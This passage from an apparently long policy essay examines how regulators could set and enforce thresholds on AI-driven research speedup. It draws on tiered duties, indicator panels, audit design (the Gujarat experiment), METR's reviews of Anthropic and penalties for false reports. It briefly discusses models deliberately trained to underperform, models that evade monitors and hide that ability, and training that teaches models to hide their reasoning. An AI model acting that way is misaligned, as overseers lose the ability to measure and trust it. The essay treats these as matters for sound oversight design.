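$$p > \frac{A}{A+M}.$$

The point-estimate rule requires *p* to be at least 50%, which makes sense if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. The lower-bound rule requires 97.5%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss. The upper-bound rule requires just 2.5%, which makes sense only if a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people who thought about it would accept either of these ratios for every duty.

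For an estimate of 1.9 with an interval about as wide as METR's, *p* is roughly 38%, if we ignore the skew in the interval and have no other information. A regulator who thought a miss was twice as bad as a false alarm would impose the duties whenever *p* was above 33%, and so would impose them here.

Accounting standards differ on a similar question. When a company expects to lose a lawsuit and can estimate the cost only as a range, with no amount more likely than another, the US standard (ASC 450) requires it to record the bottom of the range, while the international standard (IAS 37) requires the midpoint. Applied to METR's interval, the US rule would give 1.5 and the international rule 2.15. This is only an analogy, because the values in a speedup range aren't all equally likely, but it shows that experienced rule-makers can reach different answers and that companies can work under either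 rule if they know it beforehand.

Under an upper-bound rule, the private admission in Anthropic's August report that a speedup above 2 was plausible would have mattered legally, rather than the public statement that research was not yet twice as fast.

### Smaller steps

A false alarm does little harm if it only requires a developer to admit an outside evaluator, but it does a lot if it requires the developer to stop training. A law can therefore set a different trigger for each duty. It might require outside access and quarterly reports unless the upper bound is below 2, tighter security once the point estimate reaches 2, and a halt only once the lower bound reaches 2. Anthropic's 1.9 would trigger the access and the reports. Better access should then narrow the interval and make decisions about the heavier duties more reliable.

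Smaller steps also weaken the incentive to understate. In the cost model used earlier, crossing the threshold cost the company 100, and the expected penalty for understating was 50. If the rule splits that cost into four steps of 25, spaced half a point apart, the expected penalty exceeds the savings from avoiding any one step. Even with no chance of detection, the largest worthwhile distortion falls from 0.45 to 0.22.

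That result assumes the penalty stays the same for a smaller offence, which courts might resist. Many Chinese cities also seem to have adjusted their pollution readings for a very small reward, which is another reason for caution. And some duties can't be divided into small steps. If the top step is a halt, a company just below it will have almost as much reason to understate its number as it would under a single threshold.

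### Panels of indicators

A company may find it harder to understate several measures than one. Chan and colleagues propose 14, arguing that none tracks the automation of AI research perfectly and that each can make up for weaknesses in others. Five come from experiments on AI systems, such as how much less computing power is needed each year to reach a given level of performance. Two come from staff surveys. The rest come from a company's operations and organisation, including how researchers spend their time, the share of the research budget spent on computing power, the number of researchers, and which actions the company's AI systems may take without human approval.

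Several of these are harder to understate than a speedup multiple. Computing costs and headcount appear in records that companies already keep for other purposes, and tracking software can record how people spend their time without relying on self-reports. Chan's team suggests that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They also expect companies to leave out weak results on capability tests, since good results help with marketing and recruitment. Under a trigger, companies would have a reason to leave out strong results instead.

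The proposed panel is meant for monitoring and has no threshold. Anyone adding one would have to decide how many indicators must agree that it has been crossed. Suppose there are five indicators, and each independently misses a real crossing 30% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time.

| Duties begin when | Real crossings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator is over its threshold | 0.2% | 41% |
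| At least three are | 16% | 0.9% |
| All five are | 83% | 0.001% |

Requiring all five indicators to agree would make the duties easier to avoid, because a company would need to understate only one. The majority rule improves on a single indicator in both respects, but the improvement would be smaller in practice because real indicators would share some of their errors. For instance, if every indicator relies on the company's own account of what its AI agents did, one misleading account can lower them all.

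Some of the measures are also ambiguous. Fewer researchers could mean that AI has replaced them or that the company is short of money. Anthropic has been hiring, so a measure that looks for falling headcount would have revealed nothing about its speedup in 2026. A protocol would have to specify beforehand how to interpret each measure, or companies would argue about it after the results came in.

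Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a shorter set of measures, with figures from inside the company. The measures cover the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic warns that the figures would change if companies coordinated to slow down.

### Jared Kaplan's proposal

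In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer (not a co-author of the heart-trial study), wrote the December post in reply.

Kaplan points to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as well as the capability gap between GPT-4o and o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives GPT-4.5 a loss of 0.876, better than o3's loss of about 0.90, but a capability score of only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

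A very low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, so a regulator could reasonably use it to decide that a company has crossed a threshold. It would be a mistake to conclude from an unimpressive loss that the company hasn't, because a capable model may also have one.

Kaplan also thinks companies could evade a limit on loss with little sacrifice. He argues that a company could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Such a limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

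*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an absurd example of the evasion. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, so its measured loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice this, but they might struggle with an unfamiliar way of dividing text into pieces, or with a training objective other than predicting the next piece. They would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

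Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, provided a reasonable outside body adjudicates it. They expect people to notice the worst abuses and amend the standard. OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure loss on their own data, so nobody can compare the levels, but Larsen and colleagues think an outside party could fairly easily make one test set for all companies. They also point out that Pachocki himself listed the neglect of later training as one of the weaknesses of his idea.

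Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add three others: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures for models that the public can't use. He thinks the measures are compatible with Amodei's waiting period for new frontier models.

The combination is better than any one of its parts. For example, the capability measure would detect progress at a company that moved its effort into reinforcement learning to keep its loss high. But the last of the three additions is the speedup figure again, with the same disputes over baselines and attribution. A low result on the evasion measure is also hard to interpret, because a model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that ability in a test.

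### Triggers that rely less on the company's figure

Some proposals would replace the company's estimate with facts that outsiders can check more easily. Private benchmarks are a modest version, in which an outside body writes the questions and keeps them secret. Secrecy makes it hard for a company to inflate its score by training on the questions, but it is less effective when the company wants a low score, because the company could make the model do worse on everything that resembles a test of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model on research tasks and checking whether its performance jumps, and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs that it taught the model to underperform.

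Training compute is easier to count, but it has become a weaker guide to capability. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A trigger at that level would not have covered those models.

The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, which limits which models may do research, avoids measuring speed. But auditors would still have to decide whether what an AI system is doing counts as AI research, and a company could describe research as product testing or safety work. The project would like to exempt safety research and monitoring, and would give up the exemptions if companies abused them.

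Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no company be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Anyone can confirm a release date, and outsiders could test the model during the wait, so the company would find it hard to understate the model's capabilities. A company might release a weakened version and use the full one internally, so an auditor would have to rule that out. The rule would also press companies to release models quickly, including ones whose misuse risks they had not yet addressed.

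Other designs limit the resources that go into research. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because the company would have to publish the results and most of the code. If it used that share for capabilities research, its competitors would benefit too. A company could get around the customer share by having an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buying the data back, so the project would ban such purchases. It would also forbid training on customers' data.

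Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how to check what share of its computing power a company uses for each type of work. Each company would log every job its chips run, with the chip-hours, the type of work, the user and the model. In their example, slowing down means cutting capabilities research from 66% of computing power to 20%. They concede that simple logging would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. By comparison, METR's interval for Anthropic's speedup ran from about 20% below the estimate to almost 50% above it.

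A limit on computing power is easier to enforce but only loosely related to the pace of progress. A company with much better algorithms could comply and still improve its models quickly. The AI Futures Project's preferred long-run design would regulate the danger directly. Several outside assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below, say, a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Risk is the closest of these measures to what the public cares about, but also the hardest to measure. The project expects companies to press the assessors hard for low estimates, so it would start with simpler rules on computing power while the assessors gain experience.

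## Outside measurement, replication and penalties for false reports

If only the company carries out the method it registered, it can leave its best model off the list or run a benchmark carelessly, and its report will still appear to match the plan it filed. Outsiders can check the work at four levels, which catch different kinds of understatement.

### Four levels of outside check

| Level | What outsiders do | Shading they can catch | Shading they can miss |
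|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Read the company's argument and the evidence it cites | Conclusions or wording that the evidence doesn't support | Evidence that the company left out |
| Reanalysis | Rerun the calculation on the company's data | A convenient baseline, window or set of models | Missing models and badly run tests |
| New measurement | Collect their own data inside the company | Weak test runs and one-sided surveys | A brief slowdown staged for the measurement |
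| Determination | Decide whether the company has met the threshold | A convenient reading of the rule | False data, unless they also measure |

In *replication*, an independent party repeats a measurement, either from the same data (reanalysis) or from new data (new measurement).

Suppose a company's true multiple is 2.3 but it reports 1.9. If its own tables imply 2.3, a careful reviewer will notice. If it got 1.9 by choosing an unusually fast baseline, an analyst with the data can try another baseline and see the figure rise. But if the company left its newest model out of the data, the analyst will also get 1.9, and only someone who can search the company's systems or question its staff is likely to find the missing model. The company might also disclose everything and argue that the rule allows the fast baseline, in which case the facts are undisputed and it matters who makes the determination.

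A body that bases its decision on the company's own figures can be misled by them, so it also needs one of the other checks.

The best-documented review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned sabotage by AI models, not research speed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models. METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's written answers. It had interviewed one by the time of publication, and that employee's account broadly matched the answers.

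Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning (such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing). When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A company that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

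One of those practices, asking the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions, would still be useful against shading. METR's checklist for Anthropic included the assumption that nobody had trained the model to quietly lose abilities relevant to Anthropic's autonomy or AI research thresholds. A regulator could similarly ask a company what other speedup analyses it had run in the past year and what they found. A company that had published the lowest of five results would then have to reveal the other four or lie about them, and a lie is much easier to punish than shading.

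### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when companies can no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, but the rules included some safeguards. For example, a plant could use the same audit firm for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

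Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. They concluded that auditors often didn't take all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
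- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the same colleges also rechecked a sample of those plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

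| Result | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

("Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but rechecks found that 59% did. The reported pollution levels were bunched just below the limit and the actual levels were not, so the bunching came from the auditors' reporting.

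The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and auditors reported pollution levels 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than under the old one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors joining the scheme.

Plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They risked the most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had punished about a tenth of the plants by cutting off their water or electricity at least once. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator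 had never acted on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts reinforce one another. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody rechecks the readings, and audit firms that expect rechecks still gain from a reputation for leniency if the plant chooses its auditor. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

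The main difference for AI is that honest estimates of a research speedup vary widely, whereas an engineer can return to a chimney and repeat the same measurement.

Rechecks would work better on the inputs to the figure, such as benchmark scores and the dates on which staff got access to each model. If a company has lowered ten scores and an outsider reruns a random 20% of all its scores, the chance of catching at least one altered score is about 89%. If the company has altered only two, the chance is 36%, but two scores among thousands would hardly change the figure. The rechecks should be unannounced, as they were in Gujarat. The regular auditors there booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder on the day.

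### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR's 2026 arrangement with Anthropic compares well with the Gujarat reforms on financial independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and takes no compensation for its evaluations apart from free use of the companies' models. According to Brinsa, METR also had sole control of its methods and conclusions during its eleven weeks of access. METR publicly said that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. Auditors under Gujarat's old system would have been unlikely to contradict a client in this way.

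The arrangement is weaker than Gujarat's new audit system in how the evaluator is chosen. A Gujarat plant under that system could not dismiss its auditor to get a better report, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could refuse individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the work Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between capabilities and safety research, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

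METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that takes no fee still needs companies to let it in again, so access can create some of the same pressure as a fee. The prospect of a job at one of those companies can too. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

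No outside team with the same access rechecked METR's work, and METR mostly reviewed and reanalysed Anthropic's evidence. Its interviews with staff produced some new data, but Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records for the models' benchmark scores.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

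METR criticized the August report seven weeks after it came out, which is evidence against the claim about independence, at least in this case. The complaint about authority is stronger, because when Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, METR could only tell readers about it.

Anthropic has since widened the access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, it announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. It also set out a standard of independence, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard, but it is less clear whether it meets the operational part, because its team now uses Anthropic's hardware and office space.

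### The redactions

Anthropic's rights over METR's publications have varied between reviews. In 2025, a nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would use this review to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes to the text. Anthropic also asked METR to comment on the redactions in Anthropic's risk report, which METR found small, clearly marked and justified on balance.

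Companies had more control in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any participant could withdraw partway through for any reason, and each could redact or anonymise its non-public information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report omits some supporting details without a note. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication for their information, but did not seek their approval.

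A company can also keep evidence from the public without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out.

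For the November assessment, METR had a clearer right than in the spring to disclose redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It redacted key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which included most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

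Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers go faster, is serious, because rivals who learn why research sped up may also learn how to speed up their own. METR accepted a similar argument in 2025, when Anthropic withheld technical details of its training. This time, METR recorded the reason without endorsing it. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

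In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. Readers of the November assessment had to do both. Cotra adds that published evidence lets outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which would matter a lot if companies could choose their own evaluators under a speedup law. Cotra accepts that companies need some redactions to protect intellectual property.

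A second evaluator could reduce reliance on METR without revealing anything useful to rivals. It would see the same redacted evidence, form its own estimate before reading METR's, and publish only the number. If both estimates were about 2, readers would have more reason to believe that figure. If one were 1.4 and the other 2.5, readers would know that the evidence supports very different readings.

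*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis under the October arrangement, which covers six METR staff. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion, but it might have to leave out the evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

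### Raising the chance and the cost of detection

In the cost model used earlier, understatement stops altogether once the expected penalty at least equals the cost of crossing the threshold. If a forced pause would cost a company $100 million and a regulator has a 20% chance of catching an understatement, the penalty would have to be at least $500 million.

Existing fines are far smaller. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to be honest about their safety frameworks and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. With a 20% chance of detection, such a fine would fully deter understatement only if crossing the threshold cost less than $200,000. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due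 to take effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A legislator could instead penalize understatement by extending the duties. A company that avoided a year of duties by understating its speedup might face five extra years of them if caught. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be one year of duties, about what the company had avoided. The penalty would grow with the cost of the duties, and nobody would have to estimate that cost in dollars.

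SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones, which makes it more useful against shading, because a true statement can mislead. But the law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that had two respectable analyses and reported the lower result would probably rely on that exemption, and prosecutors would need evidence of why it chose that result.

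Investigators can look for that evidence with a subpoena. Internal messages might show that staff first calculated 2.2, saw the consequences of reporting it and looked for another baseline. SB 53 also requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. An attorney general could therefore compare the two versions, as METR did with Anthropic's August report, but without the company's invitation.

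An investigator first needs a reason to look, and the most likely one is probably a tip from an employee. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. It also protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who only ran the benchmarks might have to rely on more general employment law. A speedup statute could protect everyone who contributes to the figure, including contractors.

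Whether shading is illegal also affects how well the law protects people who report it. If the threshold exists only in a company's voluntary policy, an employee who reports a convenient choice of baseline may not be reporting a violation of any law. In the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle on the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic said its whistleblowing policy covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage. A regulator would do better to ask employees directly than to ask the company.

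US securities law carries larger penalties and rewards informants, who can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the main antifraud rule's ban on misleading statements, but that half-truths can. If a company tells investors its speedup is "below 2" when its own analysts think a higher value is plausible, it has a weaker legal defense than a company that says nothing.

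Securities law protects people who trade shares, and most investor lawsuits come from people who paid too much. If a company understates a speedup that investors would have welcomed, its new shareholders may have bought shares for less than they were worth. Securities law therefore deters exaggeration better than understatement. It would help more if a speedup statute required each company to send the regulator every speedup figure it gives investors and explain any difference from the official figure. The company could still use one measure for investors and another for the regulator, but the regulator would see both.

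Confidential reports to a government body would avoid much of the conflict over redactions, because rivals would not read them. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The RAISE Act sets up an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to the government on a matter within its jurisdiction, so a false report to a body such as CAISI could lead to prosecution even without an AI-specific law.

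Someone also has to check the reports. Officials in Gujarat barely looked at the audits before the experiment because they assumed the numbers were unreliable. A state emergency office that receives a quarterly summary and has no staff who can rerun the analysis would be in much the same position.

### Who should make the determination

A company that judges for itself whether it has crossed a threshold also decides how to interpret the rule and how to handle an uncertain estimate. Anthropic did both in 2026, when it declared that it had met its own threshold because of what it expected from future models. An outside body could interpret a word like "expect" the same way for every company. It could also weigh the harm of a false alarm, which falls mostly on the company, against the harm of a missed crossing, much of which falls on the public.

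The Federal Reserve already does something similar for the largest American banks. It runs its own stress test, with its own models, and uses the results to set part of each bank's capital requirement. This removes much of banks' discretion to choose convenient risk models. But banks complain that they can't check a secret model, and banking groups sued the Federal Reserve over this in 2024. An AI company would have the same complaint if a regulator set its multiple at 2.1 without explaining why, so the company should at least see the calculation and have a right to appeal.

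The outside body also has to decide how much weight to give the company's own figure. The table below assumes that the threshold is 2 and that the company and an outside evaluator estimate the multiple independently, each with a standard error of 0.3.

| Figure that counts | True 2.2, honest company: chance of escaping duties | True 2.2, company shades by 0.3: chance of escaping duties | True 1.8, honest company: chance of a false alarm |
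|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 25% | 63% | 25% |
| The average of the two | 17% | 41% | 17% |
| The outside evaluator's | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The higher of the two | 6% | 16% | 44% |

Averaging the company's figure with the outside one is best if the company is honest, since errors partly cancel, but it leaves the company with half of its influence. Using only the outside figure removes that influence but adds somewhat more chance error. A regulator could also run two outside measurements and average those. In practice, averaging would help less than the table shows, because both teams would draw on many of the same benchmarks and records and so share some errors.

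Cost is the easiest objection to answer. METR's work took half a person-year. Outside evaluators would need about eleven person-years annually to repeat it at five companies every quarter, and about 22 to run every measurement twice. Even at $1 million per person-year, that would cost $22 million, roughly a quarter of the yearly budget that IFP proposed for CAISI. Collecting new data would cost more than METR's mix of interviews and existing records, though probably not enough to change the conclusion. A levy on the companies could fund the measurements, as long as the money went into a common fund and not from each company to its own evaluator.

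Leaks are a more serious problem, because an outside body would hold secrets from several rivals. It could assign separate staff to each company and have them work only on that company's machines. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorisation can already be prosecuted. The body could also publish its determination with very little technical detail, since a determination has legal effect whether or not readers can check the evidence. Readers would still have to trust the body, as METR's readers did, but courts and legislators could see the evidence in private.

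Government bodies can become too close to the companies they oversee. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its request and found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks. US law makes some senior bank examiners who leave their jobs wait a year before working for a bank they examined. A similar rule for AI evaluators would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also make recruitment harder because AI companies pay very well.

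Outside measurement also faces a shortage of people who can do the work. Anthropic lists expertise in how evaluations can go wrong as a basic requirement, and many of those who have it already work at AI companies or have friends there. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms to assign at random, but a speedup regulator might at first have three or four qualified teams, some with conflicts of interest at several of the companies. A registered protocol would ease the shortage. Experts would make the most difficult judgments when choosing the method, and a less specialised team could then rerun benchmarks and check dates. Attributing progress to AI would still require experts, so a regulator with few of them might reasonably begin with a trigger based on the overall multiple.
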